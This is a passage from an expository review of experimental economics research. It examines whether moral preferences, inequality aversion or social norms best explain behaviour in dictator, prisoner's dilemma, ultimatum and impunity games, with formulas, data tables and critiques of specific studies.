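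A separate research group found similar effects in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) named the options "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some players and "A" and "B" for others. The moral names increased cooperation and made players, even those who had defected themselves, more willing to pay to punish a partner who had defected. Players may have cooperated more partly because they expected their partner to avoid an option labelled "cheat". Such expectations explain the punishment less well, since players by then were responding to what the partner had done.

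### Whether players are following the experimenter's cues

A player who reads that one option is "nice" may learn something about right and wrong, but may also learn what the experimenter hopes to see. The labels could therefore produce a demand effect. Capraro and Rand anticipated this objection and agreed that the labels are cues about appropriate behaviour. "The demand effect is our manipulation, rather than being a confound", they write. Demand effects normally cause trouble when researchers are studying something else, such as the size of a payoff, and an unintended cue pushes people towards the expected result, but Capraro and Rand were studying the cue itself.

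This reply works well against theories based only on payoffs. The label doesn't change the sums of money, so a preference about sums cannot explain why players follow it. The reply is a much weaker defence of moral preferences, because a player who wants to please the experimenter would also choose the nice option. That player might also give more in the dictator game, guessing that researchers approve of giving. The pattern in the table above would then reflect how much players want to please the experimenter.

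The two motives can also be hard to tell apart within one person. Someone who doesn't know whether equality or the larger total is better might take the word "nice" as advice from a person who has thought about the question. That player is both following a cue and trying to do right. The objection is strongest against players who follow the label without believing that it is evidence of what is right.

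People may follow moral labels in order to look good. In *Do Outcomes Or Perceptions Of Morality Influence Our Sense Of Generosity?*, a Science Trends summary of their experiment, Tappin and Capraro concede that their results cannot show whether people choose the right action to feel good or to look good. *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* (Capraro, Jordan and Tappin, 2021) then examined this in four preregistered experiments with 9,601 people in total. Participants played the Trade-Off Game with moral or neutral wording. For some of them, their partner in a later trust game would see what they had chosen. In a trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to another, so a good reputation could benefit them.

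Moral labels did not have a significantly greater effect when a partner was going to see the choice. If people followed the labels to impress others, the effect should have been greater. The last experiment showed that being seen can matter in this setting, because participants responded more strongly to information about what other people considered moral when their choice would be visible. Capraro, Jordan and Tappin suggest that moral labels appeal to values that people have largely made their own.

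These experiments count strongly against the idea that players follow labels to impress a partner. They are less informative about whether players do so to please the researchers, who could see the choices whether or not a partner could. A more direct test would check whether labels have less effect when even the researchers cannot link a choice to a person, or when participants know that the label comes from somebody with no interest in the result.

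Some evidence for this view comes from experiments without moral labels, including the one in which people told the truth at a cost to both players. Capraro, Halpern and Perc also describe a task by Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov in which participants guided a stick figure across a screen past five traffic lights. Each light turned red as the figure approached, and every second of waiting cost the participant money. People who waited longer gave more in the dictator game and contributed more in the public goods game. But people may have waited at a pointless red light out of obedience to the experimenter, so the task is clearer evidence of a general tendency to follow rules than of a wish to do what is right.

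The evidence makes it very hard to argue that outcome-based preferences alone explain people's choices. Moral preferences are a plausible addition, but the labelling experiments alone cannot show how much of the effect comes from conviction and how much from compliance. The small sums add to the uncertainty, since a participant in the Trade-Off Game could please the experimenter by giving up 2 cents.

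### Where the pattern fails

The link between moral choices and cooperation does not hold in every game. Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos looked for it in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is risky but nobody can gain by exploiting a cooperator. Each player could take a guaranteed 25 cents or cooperate. Two cooperators earned 40 cents each, and a player who cooperated alone earned 5 cents.

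After the stag hunt, 436 people played the version of the Trade-Off Game in which the chooser earned the same either way. The labels had their usual large effect on that choice, but people who followed them had been no more cooperative in the stag hunt than people who did not. When the larger total was labelled generous, 61% of those who chose it had cooperated, compared with 63% of the others. When equality was labelled fair, 59% of those who chose it had cooperated, compared with 73% of those who chose the larger total despite its unfavourable label.

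The researchers concluded that a preference for larger totals, not a moral preference, drives cooperation in the stag hunt. The evidence that a preference for larger totals matters is thin, because it comes from only one of the two label groups. The absence of a moral link is clearer, and the reason may be that fewer people see cooperation in this game as morally right. In the researchers' survey, 61% of 87 people called it morally right, compared with 81% for the prisoner's dilemma.

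Self-interest is another possible explanation. In this stag hunt, cooperating earns more on average than playing safe if the chance that the partner cooperates is above 20 in 35, or about 57%. About 63% of players cooperated, so cooperating earned about 27 cents on average, compared with 25 for playing safe. Many players may have cooperated because they expected to profit, and a person's moral views need not predict such a choice. The result therefore means that the moral account covers fewer kinds of cooperation, but it is little evidence against that account in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always costs the player money.

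Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos propose that people see an act as moral largely because it is costly to the person who does it. They acknowledge that cost can't be the only reason, since the moral labels in their Trade-Off Game affected people's choices even though neither option cost the chooser anything.

Capraro and Perc attribute both giving and costly punishment, such as rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game, to a wish to do right. If one general wish caused both, people who give more should also punish more, but Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and Rand found no correlation between the two. Capraro and Perc reply that different moral standards may be involved, so that one person feels bound to help others and another feels bound to punish unfairness. The formula allows for this, because *P* can differ from person to person and from action to action. To predict what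 someone will do in a new game, a researcher therefore has to know both how much that person cares about doing right and what they think is right in that game.

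## The view that people care about payoffs, and the test of the ultimatum game

The outcome-based view is a simpler theory that doesn't assume people want to do what is right. It holds that people care about how much money each player ends up with, and that they describe the division they already prefer as the right one. Someone who dislikes inequality will say that half is the right amount to give in the dictator game. Someone who wants the total to be large will say that handing over the money is right in the prisoner's dilemma, because the partner receives 20 cents for the 10 cents the player gives up.

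This view cannot explain the labelling experiments, in which people changed their choices when only the wording changed. It explains choices better in games with neutral instructions. Its best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, where nearly everyone says the right offer is half, but moral preferences seem to have little to do with what people offer.

### Disliking inequality

The best-known version of the theory comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). For a player who earns *x* while the other player earns *y*, the value of the outcome is

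*u* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The expression max(*y* − *x*, 0) is the amount by which the other player is ahead, or zero if they are not. The weight *α* measures how much a player minds being behind, and *β* how much the player minds being ahead. (This *α* is not the *α* in the public goods formula.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so *α* is never smaller than *β*. They also keep *β* below 1, since a player with a *β* of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead.

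Consider a dictator with 10 cents who gives away *g* cents, up to half. The dictator keeps 10 − *g* and is ahead by 10 − 2*g*, so the outcome is worth

(10 − *g*) − *β*(10 − 2*g*) = 10(1 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1)*g*.

Each cent given away costs the dictator one cent and narrows the lead by two. Giving is worthwhile if 2*β* is greater than 1, so a dictator gives 5 cents if *β* is above one half and nothing if it is below. Nobody gives more than 5 cents, because that would cost money and put the dictator behind.

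The formula may also explain why more people call half right than give it. A dictator with a *β* of 0.3 keeps all 10 cents but would choose an equal split if it cost nothing, and answering a survey costs nothing. However, Fehr and Schmidt roughly estimate that 30% of people have a *β* of zero and do not mind being ahead. If that held for Capraro and Rand's participants, then at least 19% of them called half right without having this preference for equality, since only 11% named another amount. Those participants may have pictured themselves as the recipient or reported something other than a preference about money.

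We can't tell what a dislike of inequality implies until we know what people count as equal. Fehr and Schmidt argue that this is obvious in a laboratory, because participants arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and receive their roles at random.

The weakest part of the theory is its prediction that dictators give either half or nothing. About 60% of Forsythe's dictators gave an amount in between, and Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data clearly refute the prediction. They propose that people mind each extra cent of inequality more as the gap widens, which makes the theory fit the data but also makes it harder to refute. A dictator might then give 3 cents of 10, because the remaining gap of 4 cents is too small to be worth paying to close.

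### Valuing the total

Some people willingly increase inequality if doing so makes the total larger. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a formula in 2002 that allows for this, and Capraro and colleagues describe it in their review. When a player is ahead, it works exactly like Fehr and Schmidt's, with a weight *ρ* in place of *β*. When a player is behind, it values the outcome at

*x* + *σ*(*y* − *x*).

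A player with a negative *σ* minds being behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's theory, while a player with a positive *σ* is glad that the other person gets extra money. If the choice is between 5 cents each and 5 cents for the player with 9 for the other person, a player with a negative *σ* will choose 5 cents each, and a player with a positive *σ* will choose the second option.

Charness and Rabin used a series of dictator games to compare inequality aversion with the theory that people put a positive weight on both players' earnings. Inequality aversion was consistent with 75% of the choices, and the other theory with 97%. The moral opinions of Kurschilgen's students also tended to favour larger total earnings. The ordinary dictator game can't distinguish between the two theories, because the total is fixed and the dictator ends up with less than the other player only if he or she gives away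 more than half.

Economists now use the term "social preferences" for more than preferences about outcomes. *Social Preferences*, a review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, also covers merit, luck, reciprocity, guilt and people's concern for their own image. Someone who would share a windfall equally but not a wage has a social preference in this broad sense, but it isn't based purely on outcomes.

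### Fear of being exploited in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's choice also depends on what the partner will do. Suppose a player who dislikes inequality is certain that the partner will hand over the 10 cents. If the player hands over too, both earn 20 cents, and the outcome is worth 20 to the player. If the player keeps the money, the player earns 30 and the partner 0, which is worth 30 − 30*β* to the player. The player therefore cooperates if *β* is above one third. This threshold is lower than the dictator's one half because giving up 10 cents here closes a gap of 30 cents, while each cent the dictator gave away closed only two cents of the gap.

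If the partner is certain to keep the money, handing over would leave the player with nothing and the partner with 30, an outcome worth −30*α* to the player. Keeping leaves both with 10, which is better for the player however much they dislike inequality.

Most players are somewhere between these two certainties. If *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates, handing over is better when

20*p* − 30*α*(1 − *p*) > 30(1 − *β*)*p* + 10(1 − *p*),

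which simplifies, for a player whose *β* is above one third, to

*p* > (1 + 3*α*) / (3*α* + 3*β*).

A player with both weights at 0.6 will cooperate only if they think the chance that the other player cooperates is above 78%. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, this threshold is never below two thirds, even for a player who dislikes inequality as much as the theory permits. Such a player may say that cooperation is right and still defect for fear that the other player will.

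Only about 35% of Capraro and Rand's players cooperated, which is below the threshold. If players had guessed this rate correctly, none of them would have cooperated out of a dislike of inequality. The theory can explain the cooperation that occurred only if many players greatly overestimated how likely their partners were to cooperate, or if some valued the total payoff and did not mind earning less than their partners.

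Players seem to be too optimistic about how many others will cooperate. In *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schneider and Shields, 2022), 150 students in California played six prisoner's dilemmas for money and guessed how many others would cooperate, with a $5 reward for a correct guess. On average across the six games, they expected 55% of the others to cooperate, but only 33% did.

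The students also said what they would do if they already knew the partner's choice. If the partner had defected, between 1% and 8% cooperated, depending on the game. This is hard to explain if people care only about everyone's total earnings, since cooperating with a defector raised the partner's earnings by five times what it cost the student. If the partner had cooperated, between 27% and 57% cooperated, with an average of 42%.

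Removing the fear of exploitation thus raised cooperation modestly, from 33% to 42%. Most students kept the money even when they knew that their partner had cooperated. Fear can explain part of the gap between what people call right and what they do, but many players probably kept the money because they wanted it.

Schneider and Shields also tested whether students cared more about equality or the total payoff. In one game mutual cooperation paid both players $4, and in another it paid one player $4 and the other $6. Someone who values the total should cooperate more in the second game, but students in the $4 role cooperated less, at 24% compared with 37%. Schneider and Shields conclude that inequality aversion explains cooperation better than concern for the total does. But when students in this role knew their partner had cooperated, the rates were almost the same, at 35% and 37%. Evidently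 an unequal result bothered them little when it was certain, so uncertainty may also explain part of the 13-point difference.

Outcome-based theories can explain some of the labelling experiments through players' beliefs about their partners. People cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma named the "community game" than in one named the "Wall Street Game", and Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the friendlier name makes players more hopeful about what the other will do. This explanation does not work for the dictator game or the Trade-Off Game, where only one person chooses.

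### Why ultimatum offers are high

Fehr and Schmidt's formula works particularly well in the ultimatum game. A responder who accepts 3 cents out of 10 ends up 4 cents behind, so accepting is worth 3 − 4*α*. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is worth zero, so the responder rejects 3 cents if *α* is above three quarters. In general, a responder rejects any share smaller than *α*/(1 + 2*α*), which is always less than half.

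A proposer with a *β* above one half offers half, as the same person would in the dictator game. Other proposers would like to offer less but have to consider the responder. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of responders will take anything, 30% insist on a quarter, 30% insist on a third, and 10% insist on four ninths. Against these responders, a completely selfish proposer with 10 cents does best by offering 4:

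| Offer | Share of responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 60% | 4.2 cents |
| 4 cents | 90% | 5.4 cents |
| 5 cents | 100% | 5.0 cents |

Selfish people and people who dislike inequality thus make similar offers. Fehr and Schmidt chose the percentages to fit the results of ultimatum games, so that fit alone is not evidence for the theory. The evidence comes from other games, including an experiment in which nine proposers competed to make a deal with one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. In each of four countries, proposers were offering almost the whole sum within about six rounds. The theory predicts this for any mixture of selfish and inequality-averse people, because no proposer can prevent an unequal outcome alone and each would rather be the one who makes the deal.

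Researchers disagree about how far fear of rejection explains proposers' offers. Capraro cites a study by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which the most common offer was the one that earned proposers the most, given how often responders rejected. In another study, 60% of proposers offered more than the amount that would have earned them the most. In most of 15 small-scale societies, the most common offer was higher than a selfish proposer would make. Proposers who made these higher offers must have had some further motive, which could be a dislike of inequality or a wish to do right.

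### The 2018 test of moral preferences

Capraro designed an experiment to find out which it was. Its 575 participants played the ultimatum game for 10 cents, once as proposer and once as responder, with the Trade-Off Game in between.

Capraro assumed that each participant was one of three types. In the Trade-Off Game, people who dislike inequality always choose the equal division, self-interested people always choose the larger total, and moral people choose whichever option the instructions call nice. The label therefore determines which types end up together, and the average offers of the resulting groups show how each type behaves:

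| Label | People who chose equality | People who chose the larger total |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality is nice** | Inequality-averse and moral: 46% | Self-interested: 48% |
| **Larger total is nice** | Inequality-averse: 50% | Self-interested and moral: 44% |

Groups that included moral people offered less, whereas they should have offered more if moral preferences led to high offers. The average offer was 44% when moral people joined the self-interested in the bottom row, compared with 48% for the self-interested alone. In Capraro's model, dislike of inequality produces the highest offers, followed by self-interest, and moral preferences play no part.

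But the model also implies that moral people made lower offers than selfish people, which is strange when nearly everyone says that offering half is right. The names of these types may be misleading. Someone firmly convinced that equality is right will ignore a "nice" label on the larger total, and the model will classify this person as inequality-averse. The people it classifies as moral are those who follow the label. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people who follow moral labels make high offers, but a poor test of whether people with strong moral convictions do.

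All four averages also lie between 44% and 50%, so the differences between them are too small to show much effect of any motive. Some of the groups were probably small. In Capraro and Rand's first experiment, only 5.6% of people chose equality when the larger total was the nice option. At that rate, the 50% average would come from about 16 people.

Capraro states in the abstract that moral preferences have "no causal impact" on behaviour in the ultimatum game, but is more cautious in the discussion, distinguishing between playing no major role and playing no role. The caution is appropriate because the evidence is a correlation between choices in two games. The conclusion about offers has some independent support. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured how long people waited at pointless red lights and found no correlation between waiting and ultimatum offers.

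### Offers without the risk of rejection

The impunity game is a better way to separate fear of rejection from a proposer's other motives, because rejection doesn't affect the proposer. As in the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of money and a responder states a minimum acceptable offer. If the offer is too low, however, only the responder loses the money. The proposer keeps the rest and never learns of the rejection. *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) compared the two games in two studies with 2,572 people in total. The stakes were 10 cents in the first study and 10 pence in the second.

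In the first study, 819 people played the ultimatum game and 723 played the impunity game, all of them in both roles. In the second, which had 1,030 participants, some received an extra instruction: "please decide according to what you think is morally right". The table gives the share of people who offered or demanded exactly half:

| | Ultimatum game | Impunity game |
|---|---|---|
| **Offered half** | | |
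| First study | 84% | 61% |
| Second study, no moral instruction | 81% | 66% |
| Second study, moral instruction | 89% | 78% |
| **Demanded half** | | |
| First study | 49% | 32% |
| Second study, no moral instruction | 47% | 37% |
| Second study, moral instruction | 50% | 56% |

Players were randomly assigned to games, so the difference in offers measures the effect of the responder's power to hurt the proposer. The difference was 23 percentage points in the first study and 15 in the second. The most profitable offer in the ultimatum game was half, which is also the offer most people call right. In the first study, offering half earned proposers close to 5 cents, since responders almost always accept it. Offering 4 cents would have earned them about 3 cents on average at best, because at least 49% of responders would have turned it down.

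Most people also offered half in the impunity game, where doing so could only cost them money. Dictators usually give less, although they face the same incentives. The average impunity offer in the first study was 38% of the money, compared with 28% or 29% in Capraro and Rand's dictator games. Some proposers may have disliked the thought of being refused, even though they would never hear of it, or the word "offer" may have suggested a fair deal.

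Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure moral preferences in the first study. Respondents report how much they care about five areas of morality: care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In the impunity game, each extra point on the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 5 was associated with an offer about 0.45 cents higher. In the ultimatum game, the difference was 0.02 cents, indistinguishable from zero.

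Because ultimatum offers varied about half as much as impunity offers, any link with them would look weaker, probably about half as strong, but the researchers found practically none. Similarly, people who followed the moral labels in a version of the Trade-Off Game offered more in the impunity game but not in the ultimatum game.

The moral instruction tests cause and effect more directly. It raised the average impunity offer from 4.3 to 4.9 pence. The average ultimatum offer rose from 4.8 to 4.95 pence, which was not statistically significant, though it had hardly any room to rise further. With the instruction, offers in the two games no longer differed significantly. Asking people to do what is right raised impunity offers to the level that the threat of rejection had already produced in the ultimatum game.

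For proposers, the newer studies agree with the 2018 result and add an explanation. Moral concern affects how much people offer when they can offer little without risking rejection. When a low offer is likely to be rejected, people with little moral concern also offer half, so their offers no longer differ from those of people with more moral concern.

### Why responders reject low offers

The evidence about responders has changed more. In 2018 Capraro found that people who chose the equal division in the Trade-Off Game demanded more as responders, whichever option was labeled nice. In his analysis, moral people demanded about as little as selfish people. He concluded that a dislike of inequality explains high demands.

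But the averages do not fit the model well. People who chose equality demanded 41% when it was the nice option and 38% when it was not. According to the model, this group included moral people only when equality was nice, so moral people must have demanded more than 41% on average. People who chose the larger total demanded 35% when equality was nice and 34% when the larger total was nice. This group included moral people only when the larger total was nice, so they must have demanded less than 34% on average. These conclusions contradict each other, but the differences are small enough to be chance, so the experiment did not establish much about moral responders.

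In the first study by Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, people with higher scores on the moral questionnaire demanded more. Each extra point was associated with a demand about 0.2 cents higher, a statistically significant link in both games. The Trade-Off Game measure, which had shown no such link in 2018, also showed one in both games. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had also found that people who waited longer at red lights rejected more ultimatum offers.

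The moral instruction instead raised the average demand in the impunity game from 3.4 to 4.2 pence and left it unchanged in the ultimatum game, at about 4 pence. Responders had plenty of room to demand more, since only about half demanded an equal share, while 72% of survey participants had called that the right minimum.

Together, the two studies only partly revise the 2018 conclusion. People with stronger moral concerns tend to demand more in the ultimatum game, but nobody has shown that thinking about what is right makes them do so.

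The impunity game is also a serious problem for outcome-based theories. A responder who rejects 3 cents in this game gets nothing, while the proposer still keeps 7. Rejecting costs the responder money and widens the gap between them from 4 cents to 7. A person who is selfish, dislikes inequality, or values the total has no reason to do this. Yet 32% of responders in the first study demanded half, and the average demand was about 3 cents. All of them had correctly answered questions about the rules. They may have been refusing on principle to take part in an unfair deal, which would cost them a few cents at most.

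Impunity responders who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity demanded more, while those who put more weight on care and fairness demanded less, perhaps because they saw no point in rejecting an offer when the proposer would never find out. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

How often people reject offers also depends on what rejection is called. In an experiment by Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues (2017), which Capraro and colleagues describe, some responders could choose "rejecting the proposer's offer" and others "reducing the proposer's payoff". The two choices had the same consequences, but fewer people chose the second, and people judged it to be more wrong. A theory that people care only about payoffs cannot explain either result.

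This experiment suggests that the survey's 72% figure depends on how the question was worded. Participants named a minimum offer to accept, which draws attention to what the responder deserves. If they had been asked whether it is right to reduce the proposer's payoff to zero, fewer might have agreed.

Responders may also care about where the money came from. In *The Role of Morals in Three-Player Ultimatum Games* (Casal, Fallucchi and Quercia, 2018), proposers could increase the sum at the expense of a humanitarian charity. Responders who knew that a proposer had done this were more willing to reject unfair offers. Casal and colleagues interpret this as a refusal to take part in immoral transactions. The result also fits outcome-based theories if responders count the charity's loss along with their own earnings.

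Some rejections have nothing to do with fairness. Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues found people who rejected low ultimatum offers but gave nothing as dictators. A person who disliked inequality strongly enough should also have shared as a dictator. These responders seem to have acted from spite, a wish not to let the other person come out ahead. In the ultimatum game, their choices look the same as those of someone who rejects an unfair offer on principle.

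### Doing what one calls right for another reason

In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of people call cooperation right, but about 35% cooperate. In the ultimatum game, 92% call half the right offer, and more than 80% offer it. Conduct matches stated judgement more closely in the ultimatum game, but results from the moral questionnaire and the moral instruction suggest that morality has less influence on offers there than in the impunity game. Both were clearly related to offers in the impunity game, where fewer people offered half, but neither was clearly related to offers in the ultimatum game.

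Most people offer half even when they have no rejection to fear. Fear of rejection explains why the proportion rises from most people to almost everyone in the ultimatum game. A proposer who thinks half is right, one who dislikes inequality and one who only wants the responder to accept can all offer half (5 cents), so the offer is little evidence of the proposer's motive.

The review by Capraro, Halpern and Perc mentions the 92% figure, along with the 72% for responders, in a passage that collects evidence that moral preferences can explain behaviour in these games. The passage leaves out the main result of the paper that reported these figures, which was that moral preferences did not explain ultimatum offers. It also says that 72% of responders called *offering* half right, although the question was about the minimum they should accept. The 92% figure shows that people regard half as the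 right offer, but the evidence that moral concerns lead anyone to offer more comes from the impunity game.

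## The view that the answers report social norms

Nine in ten participants named the same amount as right in the dictator game, although they had never discussed the game with one another. Perhaps they had all learned the same rule. On this view, a participant who says that half is right is reporting what people in their group approve of, much as a local might tell a visitor that people here tip waiters. Players would then share or cooperate because they expect others to follow the rule and to approve of following it.

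The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has developed the view in most detail. She argues that every culture has shared scripts for dividing things fairly, so nobody's judgement of fairness is completely independent of what their group considers fair in the circumstances. The script for a windfall between strangers may call for an equal split, while the script for a wage may not. Such scripts would help explain why participants agree about the ordinary dictator game but change their answers when a few words of the instructions change.

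### Following a rule if others do

Bicchieri thinks that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think one ought to (a normative expectation). In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso define social norms as regular patterns of behaviour that arise from such conditional preferences in games where people's interests partly conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, what people think one ought to do will match what they do only if they have the conditional preference and also expect others to conform.

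A small calculation shows what this means for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that keeping the 10 cents feels as bad as losing *k* cents to a player whose partner hands the money over, but costs nothing in conscience if the partner keeps the money too. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, handing over is worth 20*p* and keeping is worth 30*p* + 10(1 − *p*) − *kp*. Handing over is better when

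*p* > 10/*k*.

A player with a *k* of 20 cooperates if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. Two such players will both cooperate if they trust each other and both keep their money if they don't. They may call cooperation right in either case. A player with a *k* below 10 never cooperates.

The students in Schneider and Shields's experiment behaved roughly this way, cooperating far more often with a partner who had cooperated than with one who had defected. But a dislike of inequality predicts the same pattern, so the prisoner's dilemma is poorly suited to detecting the influence of norms. Most of the better evidence comes from dictator games, where nobody has to guess what a partner will do.

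### Paying people to name the group's rule

A norm of sharing explains very little about why people share if the only evidence for the norm is that they share. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) found a way to measure the norm separately, using people who never played the game.

The 199 participants, in Pittsburgh and Michigan, read about a person, Individual A, who had to divide some money. They rated every choice open to A on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the experimenters drew one choice at random. Anyone whose rating of that choice matched the most common rating in the session earned an extra $5 or $10. The scale had no neutral point, since participants might have converged on it simply because it was in the middle.

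The raters were thus playing a coordination game, in which each person does best by giving the same answer as the others. The payments didn't favour any particular rating, so the raters needed a shared idea of which one to give. Krupka and Weber assume that this idea is the social norm.

Experimenters can pay people for matching others' ratings because they can count the ratings and see who matched, but they cannot check a private opinion. Paying for matches would also distort answers to a question about private opinions, since someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all $10 would earn more by marking it "very inappropriate" if the others will do the same.

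Some evidence suggests that raters do answer for the group. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) applied the method to tipping and punctuality, where customs differ between countries. Krupka and Weber reported from an early version of that work that students born abroad gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country. The ratings also don't seem to depend on the rater's own interests. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that norms were stable across dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game.

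In the ordinary dictator game, 83% of Krupka and Weber's raters marked an equal split "very socially appropriate", close to the 89% of Capraro and Rand's participants who called giving half morally right. We would expect this similarity if the moral answers were reports of the group's rule, but equally if most people sincerely believe in equal shares and know that others do too. Krupka and Weber's instructions also made social and moral judgments harder to separate, because they explained "socially appropriate" as "consistent with moral or proper social behavior".

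### Giving and taking

Krupka and Weber compared two versions of the dictator game. In the giving version, the dictator started with $10 and the other person with nothing. In the taking version, both started with $5, and the dictator could give or take up to $5. The same eleven final divisions were available in both, but raters judged them differently. The table converts the ratings to a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate):

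| Dictator ends with, other ends with | Giving version | Taking version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Leaving the other person with $2 looks mildly stingy if the dictator gave the $2, and worse if the dictator took $3. The ratings differ most for divisions like this one, which fall between an equal split and taking everything, so Krupka and Weber predicted that dictators in the taking version would avoid them. They expected more dictators to split equally, and the rest to take everything more often.

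A different group of students then played for real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% of dictators split equally in the giving version and 37% in the taking version. In the giving version, 24 of 48 left the other person between $1 and $4, compared with 15 of 49 in the taking version. Sixteen dictators in each version left nothing, which was 40% of those who gave less than half in the giving version and 52% in the taking version. The difference between 40% and 52% is small for a sample of 71 people, although it was statistically significant in Krupka and Weber's regression. Dictators moved the banknotes between envelopes in private, and the experimenters could not tell who had given what, so the dictators are unlikely to have chosen as they did to please the experimenters.

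Krupka and Weber describe a dictator's choice with the formula

*u*(*a*) = *V*(*π*(*a*)) + *γ* × *N*(*a*),

where *V* is the value of the money earned, *N*(*a*) is the group's rating of action *a*, and *γ* is how much the dictator cares about it. From the choices, they estimated that moving from the bottom of the scale to the top was worth $5.66 to the average dictator, or $2.83 a point. In the giving version, keeping everything is then worth 10 − 0.80 × 2.83, or $7.74, and an equal split is worth $7.46. In the taking version the figures are $7.45 and $7.63, so the equal split comes out ahead. Small differences in the ratings can tip the choice because the two options are so nearly level.

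The same method helps explain two results that outcome-based preferences cannot. Some dictators who share when they must play will leave the game if they can. Raters gave an average of −0.07 to leaving quietly with all $10, but −0.80 to playing and keeping it. When John List let dictators take a dollar from the recipient, gifts shrank, and raters were much less harsh about giving nothing (−0.26, compared with −0.75 without the option to take). In both cases, a dictator who wants to stay within social norms can do so while giving up less money.

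However, the price people put on appropriate conduct varies more than these examples suggest. It was $5.68 in the experiment with an exit but only $2.67 in List's, where the stakes were lower. Krupka and Weber acknowledge that weights taken from $10 games predict too many fair choices in $5 games.

The difference between giving and taking is also hard to reproduce, and Capraro and colleagues cite four other studies that did not find it. The theory could still be right if the people in those studies saw no difference in appropriateness between giving and taking, but testing this would require their ratings. Norms about taking do vary with the setting. The students in Cubitt and colleagues' study condemned a free rider less for withdrawing tokens from a joint project than for failing to contribute them, perhaps because taking from a common pool feels less like taking from a person.

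### The traffic-light task

Krupka and Weber's estimates are averages, and people presumably differ in how much they care about norms. *Norms Make Preferences Social* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2015) argues that these differences explain why some people share more than others who know the same rule. If this is right, people who follow rules in one setting should also do so in an unrelated one.

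Their test was the task with the stick figure and the five red lights. Participants began with €8 and lost 8 cents for every second that the figure took to cross the screen. At each light they could walk on at once or wait five seconds for green. Waiting at all five cost €2 and benefited nobody. The instructions said only, "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." Even so, 62.5% of participants waited the full time at every light, compared with 12.5% when the instructions merely mentioned that the lights would change after five seconds.

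The same people then played one of four games:

| Game | Difference between people who waited longer and people who waited less |
|---|---|
| **Dictator game** | Gave more |
| **Ultimatum game, proposers** | No clear difference in offers |
| **Ultimatum game, responders** | Demanded more, but only at the extremes |
| **Trust game** | Returned more, but did not send more |
| **Public goods game** | Kept contributing when grouped with each other |

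The links for individuals are modest. Among 67 dictators, the correlation between waiting and giving was 0.19, just short of statistical significance. Among ultimatum game responders it was almost zero, and Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found a difference only when they compared the most obedient tenth, who demanded an average of €5 of the €16, with the least obedient tenth, who demanded €2. Each of those groups had seven people.

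The public goods game gave a stronger result. The same four people played ten rounds together, so it was not a one-shot game. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov put the more obedient participants in some groups and the less obedient in others, without telling them. Both kinds of group began by contributing 58% of their money, but by the last round the more obedient groups were contributing 64% and the less obedient 29%. In groups formed at random, however, a person's waiting time did not predict how much they contributed. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov infer that the norm is to contribute as long as others do, which is close to Bicchieri's account. They also used Krupka and Weber's method with new participants, who judged keeping one's money more leniently the less the others had contributed.

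Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept that people may wait because they are obeying the experimenter, but argue that yielding to the experimenter's wishes shows the sensitivity to norms that the task is meant to measure. If people do wait for that reason, however, they are following a rule set by a person in authority, which is weak evidence that players follow a rule their own group holds.

In the ultimatum game, moral answers seem stricter than the social norm, which is a puzzle for anyone who thinks they merely report norms. The raters judged €4 out of €16 the most appropriate minimum demand, though they rated every demand up to half about equally appropriate. In Capraro's survey, 72% of participants said that the right minimum was half. The difference may come from the question format, since a person who finds every demand up to half acceptable but must name one could easily choose half.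 It may also come from the samples, since the raters were students in the Netherlands and the survey participants were Americans.

### When people approve of one thing and do another

What people expect others to do usually matches what they expect others to approve of. In *Do the right thing: but only if others do so*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) shifted dictators' expectations towards either selfishness or fairness to separate the effects of these two kinds of expectation. When the two conflicted, dictators' choices depended on what they expected other dictators to do. After controlling for expected behaviour, Bicchieri and Xiao found no significant effect of what dictators thought other dictators approved of.

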